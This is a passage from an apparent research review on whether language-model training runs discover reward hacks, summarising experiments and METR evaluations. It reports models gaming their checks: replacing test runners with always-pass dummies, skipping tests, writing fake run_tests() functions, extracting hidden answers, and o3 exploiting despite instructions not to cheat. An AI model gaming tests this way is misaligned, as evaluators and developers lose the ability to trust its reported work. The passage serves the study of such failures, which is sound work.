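| Prompt only | Learned to exploit in most settings | Learned to exploit in most settings |
| About 70,000 invented documents only | Learned in all four runs | Learned in none of four runs |
| Both | Learned to exploit | Learned to exploit |

The second row supports the case that exploits are hard to find. The documents had taught all the models about the exploits, but the GPT-OSS models still didn't learn to use them. Golechha and colleagues note that the documents largely failed to make the models more likely to attempt an exploit unless the prompt also gave mild encouragement. But there were only four runs, all with the same training set-up.

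### Language models that needed no teaching

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, on varied coding tasks with loopholes, without telling either model about the loopholes. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily.

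A designer's belief that an exploit is out of reach is weak evidence on its own. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one set of tasks so that no single exploit would work on all of them, and they expected the models to have to think about each problem. All the tests had in common was that each was a command that reported success or failure. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that runs these commands with a dummy that always reports success. Kimi also found an exploit that worked across the whole set. Neither exploit became the model's main strategy, though Yudelson and Ivanov think either might have in a longer run.

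At AISI, GPT-OSS 120b did not learn to use the exploits during reinforcement learning, even though the invented documents had taught it about them. Something other than the choice of model must therefore explain the difference, and the most obvious candidate is the tasks. AISI used programming-contest problems with three planted exploits and removed the easy ones. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied tasks and arranged them in a curriculum, an order chosen to help the models explore. They also changed the mix as the models mastered some tasks sooner than others. A model that has learned to overwrite a test file in one task has much less left to discover in the next. Their result therefore shows that models can find exploits without being told about them, but not that they would do so with the tasks in any order.

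In a group of tasks called SWE-Fixer, GPT-OSS learned to change the test settings so that every test was skipped, but Kimi never found an exploit. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest this could be because Kimi was less inclined to exploit from the start, or because they had more trouble finding good training settings for it. Either explanation would mean that the chance of finding this exploit depended heavily on the model and the training recipe.

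They also mention that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find exploits without a prompt or documents. This account is second-hand and includes no figures. If it is accurate, it would help explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues taught their model about exploits first, and it would suggest that a well-resourced laboratory can search for exploits deliberately and still miss most of them.

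Training on many exploits did not make the two models search thoroughly either. In unfamiliar tasks they often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped, even if it had failed. In a maze task, the models could have found the file that calculated the reward, but they rarely looked at it. When they did, they exploited it successfully. The exploit was easy to use, but the models mostly missed it because finding it took a few extra steps and nothing rewarded them for taking those steps. Yudelson and Ivanov think the small penalty they applied for long answers during training may have discouraged the models from exploring.

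## What sets the chance that a single run finds an exploit

In AISI's tasks, GPT-OSS 120b failed to learn exploits it had read about, but in Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks it found exploits that nobody had told it about. Such differences are easy to explain afterwards. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which exploits a model would learn, and their forecasts for one small model were mostly right. They also suggest that a low propensity can make the per-run chance practically zero, in which case repeating the run would not help.

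### Two measurements before training

Lyu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion weights, on maths problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from a judge, a second language model that compared each answer with the correct one. Some judges of this kind mistakenly accept a lone "{" as a correct answer, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Earlier research had catalogued such patterns, and the team used 14 of them. A separate rule-based checker recorded which of the accepted answers were wrong, but its verdicts never reached the model.

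Before each run the team measured two things. The acceptance rate is the share of 471 test problems on which the judge accepts a given pattern. The other is the pattern's propensity in the starting model, which they estimated from 4,000 answers. Together with the number of answers per training step, these give the exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploit attempts per step:

exposure = answers per step × propensity × acceptance rate

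Each step used 32 problems with eight answers each, or 256 answers. If the model produces a pattern in 4% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.60, or about 6 accepted answers per step.

The original model almost never produced any of the patterns, so the researchers added them by fine-tuning. They trained the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of these with examples of each pattern. They made three starting models and rotated the amounts, so that a pattern that was rare in one model was common in another. This let them separate the effect of the model's propensity to produce a pattern from the effect of the judge.

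The team did 36 main runs of 300 steps each. In 24 of them, four judges graded either hard or easy problems. Nine more runs tested whether the results held for three other judges, and three used a model with nothing planted. Every ten steps, the team tested the model on 100 separate problems, twice each. They counted an exploit as established once its share of the answers rose by five percentage points in two tests in a row.

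Exploits became established in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure (propensity multiplied by acceptance rate) came first. Acceptance rate alone would have identified that pattern in six of these runs, propensity alone in two, and neither in five.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether a run would find an exploit. One judge was a DeepSeek model, and another was a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to grade answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate, at about 98% against 93%, but it accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of the problems, while the original accepted it on only 13%. On hard problems, exploits became established in all three runs with the fine-tuned judge and in one of three with the original.

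### Ten runs predicted in advance

Lyu and colleagues recorded the exposures before the main runs but worked out the timing from the results. Before doing ten further runs, they predicted a winner and a range of steps in which it would take hold.

In six of these runs they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure favoured one pattern while the acceptance rate or the propensity favoured the other. There were three pairs with two seeds each, and these are the results for the first seed:

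| Pattern | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure | Became established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| Claim to be correct, with no working | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | Never |
| "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
| Claim to be correct, with no working | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
| Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | Never |

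The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs, and every onset fell within the predicted range. But the ranges were wide. For the first pair, any onset from step 44 to step 153 would have counted as a success, and all six onsets came earlier than the middle of the forecast.

The prediction covers only the first exploit. In three of the six runs, the other pattern took hold later and had replaced the first by step 300, as "Thought process:" did in the run shown in the table. GRPO rewards an answer for beating its group's average, so once "{" fills most of a group, a pattern that the judge accepts more often than "{" has the advantage. The patterns that took over had started with exposures between 0.89 and 1.46, lower than that of any pattern that came first in a main run.

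The other four runs repeated earlier ones, except that a rule rejected one pattern whatever the judge decided, as if a developer had patched the flaw. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the same exploit won as before. In the other two, it blocked the exploit that had won earlier, and a different one won instead, needing only 10 more steps in one run and 20 more in the other.

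Exposure correctly predicted the winner in three of these four runs, while the acceptance rate predicted it in none. Exposure's one wrong prediction involved a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time, barely above the 26% rate for the model's ordinary answers. Patching a judge's most obvious flaw may therefore achieve nothing, and patching the right one may delay exploitation only briefly while other flaws remain.

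### What exposure leaves out

All 12 main runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight tries. On easy problems, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never became common.

The likely cause is again the comparison of answers within each group. Early in training, the judges most open to exploits accepted 61% to 67% of all answers to easy problems, so an exploit with a 60% acceptance rate did no better than an ordinary answer. On hard problems they accepted only 19% to 23% of answers, so the same exploit did much better than an ordinary answer. Each accepted exploit also carried about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems. The easy and hard problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference. Still, developers have a reason to prefer hard tasks, because a model trained with GRPO learns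 nothing from a group in which every answer succeeds.

An exploit that works on only a few tasks is also at a disadvantage. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model with about 100,000 weights on the 64 multiplication problems that pair numbers from 2 to 9. Their grader accepted one wrong answer to each problem as well as the right one. At the start, wrong answers made up about 13% of rewarded answers. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, that share fell to 2.5% during training. When the same wrong answer worked on every problem, with the grader's error rate unchanged, the share ended at 16% on average, though the ten seeds ranged from 2% to 56%.

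The difference arises because all the problems share the model's weights. When an answer fails on one problem, the model becomes less likely to give it on others. An exploit that works in one task out of thousands would therefore tend to fade, unless the model rarely tries it in the other tasks. With large training steps, however, even the wrong answers that worked on a single problem became more common.

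Ordinary training can also help or hinder an exploit before anyone rewards it as such. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 4 billion weights a bonus for irrelevant features, such as certain words or praise of its own answer. They tested eight combinations of feature and task, with one run each. In six runs the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. They suspect the features in the other two were too rare for the model to discover in the time available.

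The features with late onsets were more common in bad answers than in good ones. Self-praise took more than 450 steps to set in on both sets of tasks, and early in training its odds of appearing in a good answer were little more than half those for a bad one. Training the model to give better answers may have delayed self-praise and promoted features that good answers already had. The evidence is weak because there was only one run per combination, but it fits the earlier calculation about rewards along the way.

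### Why new seeds would not have helped

In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, halving a pattern's exposure roughly doubled the time it took to become established. A pattern with an exposure of 6 would need a little over 40 steps. We would expect this doubling if an exploit has to collect a certain number of rewards before it becomes established. The exploits that became established in the main runs had each collected between 234 and 804 rewards by then, so the number varied less than fourfold.

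No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became established in a main run. The team set this threshold using the 24 runs with the first four judges, then used it to predict whether any exploit would become established in each of the nine runs with other judges. The predictions were correct for eight of the nine.

The original model was far below this level. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers to the candidate problems matched any of the 14 patterns, or about one in 9,200. At that rate, a 300-step run, which contains 76,800 answers, would include about eight matches. Even if the judge accepted all eight and they all fit the same pattern, the model would have collected eight rewards, while the exploits that took hold had needed at least 234. In a trial run with the original model, the team counted five matches and saw no exploitation.

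If this run were repeated with new seeds, one repeat might contain four matches and another fifteen. If the propensity stayed constant and the attempts were independent, the chance of reaching 234 matches when the average is eight would be less than one in 10^200. In practice, every reward makes the pattern slightly more likely. But in the main and two-pattern runs, the winning patterns had collected only 1.2 to 3.4 times as many rewards as their starting exposure implied, and even a factor of 3.4 would turn eight rewards into fewer than 30.

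A hundred such runs would collect about 800 rewards in total, which would have been enough to teach one model nearly any of the exploits that took hold. But separate runs do not pool their rewards, so none of the hundred models would learn the exploit. In a single run a hundred times as long, the rewards could add up if the model kept producing the pattern. It might stop, though, because planted patterns tended to fade when the judge rejected them.

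A larger batch (more answers per step) would also collect more rewards. But each update averages over the whole batch, so the number of rewards needed might rise too, and the team did not vary the batch size. Changing the starting model could have a much larger effect. After the same fine-tuning, GPT-OSS 20b used exploits unasked more than five times as often as Qwen 3 32B. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty graders, describes an experiment in which eight models could overwrite the program that tested them, and only two learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone.

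This is a serious problem for the first premise of the many-runs argument, that each run has some chance of finding and learning the exploit. At a rate of one attempt in 9,200, a 300-step run is so unlikely to learn the exploit that no realistic number of repeats would help. But nearly every run would probably learn an exploit with an exposure of 6 on hard problems, unless it learned another exploit first. The per-run chance may often be close to zero or one, with a fairly narrow range of exposures giving chances in between.

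The same arithmetic applies to the dispute over the Claude 2 model that edited its reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials. One reader guessed that one case in a million attempts might be enough for training to pick up. At 256 answers a step, the observed rate gives an exposure of 0.35, or about 105 rewards in 300 steps, fewer than any exploit needed here. At one in a million, the whole run would probably contain no cases. However, a commercial training run can be far longer, and we don't know whether a larger model needs more rewards or fewer.

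That uncertainty limits the whole result, which comes from one small model whose propensities the researchers had deliberately raised. In the main runs, the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. The patterns were also short, already catalogued strings. A developer can calculate exposure only for exploits on a list, and Yudelson and Ivanov's list would not have included the dummy program that GPT-OSS replaced its tests with.

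### Measuring a propensity too small to see

Simple sampling is good enough for short runs. A pattern must appear at least 30 times in 4,000 answers to reach an exposure of 1.92, even if the judge accepts it every time. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 answers, its exposure is at most 0.19 by the rule of three.

Longer runs make much smaller propensities relevant. Over a hundred million attempts, a model would collect 300 rewards for an exploit it produces three times in a million. A tester who looked at 4,000 answers would almost certainly see no sign of it. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that random sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20, because it finds nothing in either case.

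Importance sampling can estimate the rate of a rare exploit from far fewer answers than direct sampling needs. The tester samples answers from a modified model that produces the exploit often, then corrects for the modification. Suppose the original model writes a certain exploit once in a million answers and the modified model writes it once in ten. A hundred answers from the modified model contain about ten exploits. Each was 100,000 times less likely under the original model, so it counts as 1/100,000 of an exploit. Ten of them add up to 1/10,000 of an exploit per hundred answers, which is the correct rate of one in a million.

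The estimate will be too low if the original model usually writes the exploit in a form that the modified model rarely uses. Suppose the original model also writes the exploit in a second form, once in a thousand answers, and the modified model almost never uses that form. A small sample from the modified model will miss it, and the estimate will still be one in a million, about a thousand times too low.

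In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate the probability of harmful answers. They made the modified model by shifting the original's internal activity in a direction that made refusals less likely. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Overall, they matched the results of simple sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

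Angell and colleagues also found that the chance of a harmful answer depended heavily on how a user phrased the request. When they reworded one request about how to demean people because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. If exploits are as sensitive to wording, a propensity measured on one set of tasks may be a poor predictor of the propensity on another. Their estimation method needs access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on models that do not reason in writing before they answer.

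EleutherAI tried importance sampling on exploits in coding tasks, using GPT-OSS 20b, a model that reasons before it answers. The team fine-tuned the model on examples of exploits and saved versions of it as it gradually learned to exploit. They used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning because it let them run many more experiments and gave more predictable results.

To get the modified answers, they trained a second copy of the model to write exploits without any reasoning, then let it reason again. They gave the opening words of that reasoning to the model under test, which completed the answer. For comparison, they also measured the true rate by simple sampling:

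| Saved version | Measured exploit rate | Estimate from importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00029 | 0.000000003 |
| 6 | 0.0030 | 0.000050 |
| 15 | 0.0045 | 0.00000005 |
| 25 | 0.011 | 0.00031 |
| 44 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 1.1 |

The estimates in the first three rows are too low by a factor of between 100 and 100,000. The last one is above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Early underestimates this large could make a dangerous run look safe. Under the first estimate, a run with a million attempts would probably contain no successful exploit, but at the measured rate it would contain about 290, which is more than some of the exploits in Lyu and colleagues' runs had needed. The measured rate is also rough, since it is based on two exploits in around 10,000 attempts.

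The estimates failed because the method relied on the model reasoning its way to an exploit. Early in training, most exploits looked accidental. In version 15, 35 of the 56 exploits followed reasoning with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". By version 44, only 17% did. The modified answers all began with reasoning about exploits, so they did not reflect how most early exploits arose. The estimates may have been better for exploits too rare to appear in simple sampling, but EleutherAI had no measured rate to compare them with.

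The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Over the first three saved versions, the trend perfectly separated the exploit types that later exceeded a rate of 10% from those that did not. Over only the first two, the separation was good but not perfect. This was an easy test, however, because eight of the ten negative cases came from models that EleutherAI had not trained on exploits at all. A developer needs to distinguish between exploits within a single reinforcement-learning run.

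A method that samples only from the original model might avoid the problem of the missed route. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers, then use signals inside the model to choose which beginnings seem most likely to lead to the rare event. They concentrate on those beginnings, much as Go-Explore returns to promising situations. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than simple sampling on safety-related tasks.

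All these methods have to produce an example of the behaviour before they can estimate its probability. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that need no example. The Center, a non-profit research group, is concerned with behaviour that would be catastrophic if it happened even once and may be too rare to appear in billions of samples.

The Center proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophic action from the model's internal structure. Suppose the action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, which can be calculated without finding an example of the action. The features in a real model may not be independent, and such methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling when the Center described them.

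Wu and Hilton, who also worked at the Center, compared the two approaches on outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches did better than simple sampling. Their models had at most four layers, and each output was a single token (a word or part of one), whereas a coding exploit can be a whole program.

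## Whether many runs count as many independent tries

If the recipe largely determines whether a run can learn an exploit, the average chance per run is a poor guide to whether many runs will find it. Suppose a tenth of all recipes give each run a 5% chance of finding the exploit and the rest give it no chance, so the average is 0.5%. If 1,000 runs each draw a recipe independently, the probability that at least one finds the exploit is 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%. If all 1,000 runs share one randomly drawn recipe, the probability is 10%, because 90% of recipes give no run a chance of finding it.

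The expected number of finds is five in both cases. But when the runs share a recipe, the finds cluster, with about fifty one time in ten and none otherwise. Only the first of those fifty affects whether anybody finds the exploit.

Suppose all N runs share one recipe, and let p be the chance that any one run finds the exploit. Nobody knows in advance which recipe will be used, so p is random. The chance that at least one run finds the exploit is 1 − E[(1 − p)^N], where E is the average over recipes. If each run's recipe were drawn independently, the chance would be 1 − (1 − E[p])^N. A shared recipe gives the lower chance whenever N > 1 and p differs between recipes.

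The simplest example has two runs and two equally likely recipes, one that always finds the exploit and one that never does. If each run draws its recipe separately, at least one finds the exploit 75% of the time, because they miss only when both draw the recipe that never finds it. If they share a recipe, that falls to 50%. More generally, if a recipe finds the exploit with probability p in each run, N runs with that recipe all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. This drops steeply as p rises from zero and then flattens out, so a recipe with a below-average p raises the risk of missing more than one equally far above average lowers it.

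In the earlier example, where one run in a thousand was certain to find the exploit, unequal chances made discovery more likely because every batch of a thousand runs included the one good set-up. Here, they make discovery less likely because either every run in the batch has a good recipe or none does.

Real runs fall somewhere between the two extremes. With the same assumptions as before, 1,000 runs give these results when they divide equally among different recipes:

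| Different recipes | Runs per recipe | Chance of at least one find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 65% |
| 50 | 20 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.3% |

If a tenth of recipes are capable of finding the exploit, fifty unrelated recipes do almost as well as a thousand. But if only one recipe in a thousand is capable, fifty recipes include a capable one about 5% of the time, and extra seeds can't raise the chance of finding the exploit above that.

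When runs share a recipe, failed runs are also evidence about later ones. If a laboratory makes thirty runs with one recipe and none finds the exploit, the chance that the recipe is one of the capable ones falls from 10% to about 2.3%, so another thousand runs with it would probably find nothing. For a laboratory with an unrelated recipe, the chance is still 10%.

### How much seeds and recipes differ

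Finding out which case is closer to reality requires repeating one recipe many times, then doing the same with other recipes. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did this in *SimHack*, with 325 GRPO runs across 33 recipes. They trained Qwen 3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights on LeetCode programming problems. In 305 of the runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but did not show the function. A model could get full reward by writing its own run_tests() that accepted anything. In the other 20 runs, the grader checked only the examples printed in the problem, so a model could pass by writing those answers into its code.

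Deng and colleagues define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts use the exploit. This is a much higher threshold than the rise of five percentage points that Lyu and colleagues used. To predict onset without doing the training run, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit, and anything else for each programming problem. At each simulated step, it draws some answers and adjusts the probabilities, including those for other problems, because learning an exploit on one problem makes it more likely on others. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model with one recipe, then used it to predict onset for the larger model with eight recipes.

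For each of the eight recipes, they also did ten real runs that differed only by chance. They repeatedly split the ten into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict the median of the other. The error of that prediction is a measure of how much seeds vary:

| Recipe | Error when five real runs predict | Error of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Random task order, first version | 17% | 13% |
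| Random task order, second version | 28% | 14% |
| Exploit-prone problems first | 27% | 8% |
| Exploit-prone problems last | 45% | 18% |
| Easy problems first | 9% | 10% |
| 32 answers per problem instead of 16 | 40% | 19% |
| 64 answers per problem | 22% | 8% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 23.5% | 11.3% |

The row for the lower learning rate (smaller adjustments per step) probably contains zeros because the typical run never reached the onset, not because every run behaved identically. Deng and colleagues set the onset to the last step for runs that never reached it. Without that row, the averages are about 27% and 13%.

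Even the median of five runs was therefore off by about a quarter, and single runs must vary more than that. But the runs differ mostly in when they start exploiting. If a developer stops training at the median onset, about half of the runs will have exploits, whereas nearly all runs will give the same result if training stops much earlier or much later. New seeds are useful extra tries mainly when training ends close to the typical onset, which fits the narrow range of intermediate chances in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues.

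Changing the training recipe moved the onset further. Deng and colleagues designed several task orders by hand and chose four with the simulator's help. In real runs, exploits took over 96.6% later on average with these four than with four that were more ordinary. Putting easy problems first led to an earlier onset than many of the other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems are then left for the end, when few correct answers compete with the exploit.

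The onset also tended to come earlier with more answers per problem, which makes sense if a rare exploit has more chances to appear in each group. But the onset was measured in steps, and a step with 64 answers per problem contains four times as many answers as one with 16, so the model may have needed just as many attempts in total.

A higher rate of exploits before training did not always mean an earlier onset. Lyu and colleagues predicted the winning exploit quite well from measurements of the starting model, but they compared exploits within a run, under nearly the same settings. Such measurements are less reliable for comparisons across recipes.

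Some tasks also seem to spread an exploit more than others. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to rank problems by how strongly an exploit on one raised the exploit rate on the rest. For the highest-ranked problem, they show a program that just lists the answers to the three printed examples. Laboratories that train on the same problems would share such starting points, even if the rest of their training differed.

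The AISI experiment by Golechha and colleagues has fewer runs but records *whether* models learned to exploit. When the four models had only invented documents to learn from, the two seeds of each model gave the same result. The Olmo models learned to exploit and the GPT-OSS models did not. The recipe seems to have a strong effect, but with only eight runs, chance could also explain the agreement. If the four successes had fallen on the eight runs at random, the two seeds would have matched for every model about 9% of the time.

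The seeds did differ in what else the models learned. On a test called Frame Colleague, the smaller Olmo model behaved badly in 65% of cases with one seed and 39% with the other. Seeds that give similar results for one behaviour can evidently give different results for a related one, so a developer can't measure the seed's effect on one behaviour and assume it is the same for others.

The outcome also depended on when the team looked. One run of the larger Olmo model learned to exploit and then lost the habit. In several long runs, the reward collapsed almost to zero, and the model later learned to exploit a second time, more robustly. Golechha and colleagues don't know why. A count of successful runs could miss these models if training stopped at the wrong moment.

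### One model, and rates from almost never to always

Attempts by a finished model can be just as far from independent. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes how METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, gave an early version of OpenAI's o3 two suites of tasks in software and AI research. The model exploited a flaw in 0.7% of runs on one suite, HCAST, and at more than 43 times that rate on the other, RE-Bench.

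The RE-Bench figure is an average over very different tasks. METR found exploits in 39 of 128 runs, or about 30%. All of them came from three tasks, with 6 of 24 runs on one, 12 of 28 on another and 21 of 21 on the third. If every run had an independent 30% chance, 21 exploits in a row would happen about once in 70 billion tries. A single run of the third task would have revealed the problem, while more runs of the tasks with no exploits might still have found none.

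METR suggests that o3 exploited RE-Bench more because it could see the whole scoring function there, which made the function easier to get around and may have prompted it to try. The tasks were also harder, and the model acted through different software. Direct instructions had little effect. On one task, METR told o3 in various ways to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat, with 20 runs for each wording, and o3 still planned to exploit in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 even when the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

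The 0.7% may be too low, because METR relied on another language model to flag suspicious runs on HCAST before people checked them. METR compared this method with a search for suspiciously high scores on a set of runs by an older model. Two exploits were found by both methods. The language model found two more, and the search for high scores found one that the language model missed.

The problem persists in newer models. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness, the software that lets a model act step by step. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR did not publish the overall rate, and it thinks that prompts and task wording can influence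 such rates.

The cheating was frequent enough to spoil METR's main measurement, the length of task that a model completes half of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Copies of a model can therefore use exploits very often on some tasks, but the average rate over all tasks doesn't show how many independent chances the next thousand copies will get on a task where the first thousand failed.

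### When a new method beats more runs

Some flaws stay hidden because every run has the same restriction. Researchers who train agents on Atari games usually end each game after 5 or 30 minutes of play. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* removed this cap because human records take hours to set. Some games then never ended because the emulator got stuck. This happened consistently in BattleZone and less often in Yar's Revenge, and even 20 hours of random moves neither earned a point nor finished the game.

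This fault earned nothing and could ruin a whole training run, so it was not an exploit. But a cap on playing time would also hide a rewarding flaw of the same kind, whatever the seed. The team had found the fault by chance and thought other games might have similar ones. The team replaced the cap with a rule that ends a game after five minutes without reward.

In the same experiments, one learning algorithm learned to play Asteroids indefinitely in all five runs, while a related algorithm did so in none of its five. The team chose which games to repeat partly because the first runs differed, but the four later seeds showed the same difference. Endless play is a legitimate skill rather than an exploit, so the comparison shows only how much a change of algorithm can matter. The three runs of each of the two evolution strategies on Q\*bert were too few to reveal such a difference.

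Algorithms can also fail in the same way because their designers follow the same convention. The Atari agents in these experiments learned from rewards limited to between −1 and 1. In Bowling, a perfect series of strikes earns a single reward of 300, which the limit reduces to 1. The agents therefore learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. By the same logic, a bug that gave a million points at once would be worth no more to such an agent than a single pin. Training with more seeds would not change this unless the limit also changed.

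Golechha and colleagues had a similar experience with language models. Models that had read the documents did not exploit at all until the researchers encouraged exploration, which they did by enlarging the groups of answers and letting each update raise the probability of unusual answers further. Switching to much harder problems also made exploits more consistent. A laboratory that had kept its original settings and run more seeds might have concluded that the exploits were out of reach.

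### A weakness that years of self-play missed

The best-studied example of a shared blind spot comes from the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself for more than 15,000 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

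Unlike self-play, their method rewards the attacking program for beating a frozen copy of KataGo, which never learns from its defeats. The training uses only the attacker's moves. While planning, the attacker can use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. At first the attacker plays randomly and would lose nearly every game, so it starts against older, weaker versions and moves to stronger ones when it wins often enough.

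After 20 GPU-days of training, 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, the first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without lookahead. It tricked KataGo into passing when the attacker was ahead under the rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a rule about passing, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues repeated the search against the patched program and found a different weakness. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that they judge much stronger than the best human players. Amateurs can easily beat the attacker, so it doesn't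 win by being good at Go.

Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find and repair the easy weaknesses, so the ones that remain tend to be those it is bad at finding. Similarly, exploits that many training runs miss are probably hard for that kind of run to find, but this doesn't mean they are hard for every kind of search to find. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

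Other teams' programs had the same weakness as KataGo. People used the ring attack to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The attacking program, which had trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Counting these programs as separate tries at finding the weakness would have been misleading, since none of them had learned to avoid it.

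Later work narrowed down what the programs had in common. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added training games that began from ring positions. A newly trained attacker still beat the resulting network in 56% of games, even when KataGo did a great deal of lookahead.
- The researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final program beat all the attackers it had trained against, but a new one beat it in 81% of games with less than 5% of its training compute, when it used a moderate amount of lookahead.
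- They trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the usual type was to blame. Ring attacks beat it too.

The third result rules out the usual network type as the cause. Tseng and colleagues think the likeliest remaining cause is self-play, because a program that only plays opponents that reason as it does may have little incentive to explore. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a comparable program without self-play.

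The researchers' own searches were not independent either. In the nine rounds, each attacker started from the previous one, and all of them used some form of the ring attack. When the researchers instead started from an early version of the original attacker to encourage exploration, one search found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. Another search from the same early version found the ring attack again.

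The KataGo result can be read as support for either side. A huge amount of self-play missed something that a smaller search with another method found, which counts against relying on a long record of misses. But in one respect the successful search was closer to an ordinary training run than self-play was, because a model that trains against a fixed grader is also learning to beat an opponent that doesn't adapt. Such a model often lacks the series of weaker opponents that gave the Go attacker early wins to learn from.

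### How different are the laboratories?

Published experiments on language models overlap a lot. EleutherAI, Lyu et al. and Deng et al. all used Qwen models, and EleutherAI, AISI, and Yudelson and Ivanov all used GPT-OSS models. Most of these teams trained on programming or maths problems, and several used GRPO or a closely related method. If small Qwen models trained this way cannot find some exploit, the experiments in dozens more papers might miss it for the same reason.

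The largest companies train models on mostly private tasks, so their recipes may overlap less. Golechha and colleagues could not exactly copy Anthropic's experiment because they knew too little about its training methods. The differences researchers can observe are also large enough to matter. Kimi never found an exploit that GPT-OSS learned in the same group of tasks, and in another experiment only two of eight models learned to exploit their test program through reinforcement learning alone. Deng and colleagues considerably changed when exploiting began just by rearranging the problems.

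On the other hand, METR saw similar exploits from OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and considered them a general problem, not specific to one developer. Those were common exploits, which models trained with many different recipes find. The overlap doesn't prove that different companies' models will also miss the same rare exploits, but it does suggest that their training has a good deal in common.

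Laboratories also replace their training recipes every few months. A new model has different propensities, and its developers usually change the tasks and the algorithm too, so each generation is partly an independent try. Older models' failure to find an exploit is therefore weaker evidence that future models will miss it, and training runs vary more over several years than at any one time.

Nobody has measured how many effectively different recipes all this amounts to. Doing so would require several laboratories to train on the same flawed tasks, each with several seeds, and to record which runs learned which exploits. Deng and colleagues plan to release such records for their 325 runs, but those runs cover two sizes of one model family and two loopholes.

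## How the number of exploits found grows with total search

Even if all runs were independent, they could be almost certain to find some exploit but very unlikely to find a particular one, such as the blinking-platform bug in Q\*bert.

If flaw *i* has a per-run chance of pᵢ, N independent runs find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N, as before. Adding this up over all the flaws gives the expected number of different exploits found:

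expected finds = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

The sum is correct even if finding one flaw makes another easier to find within the same run, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

### Seventy flaws

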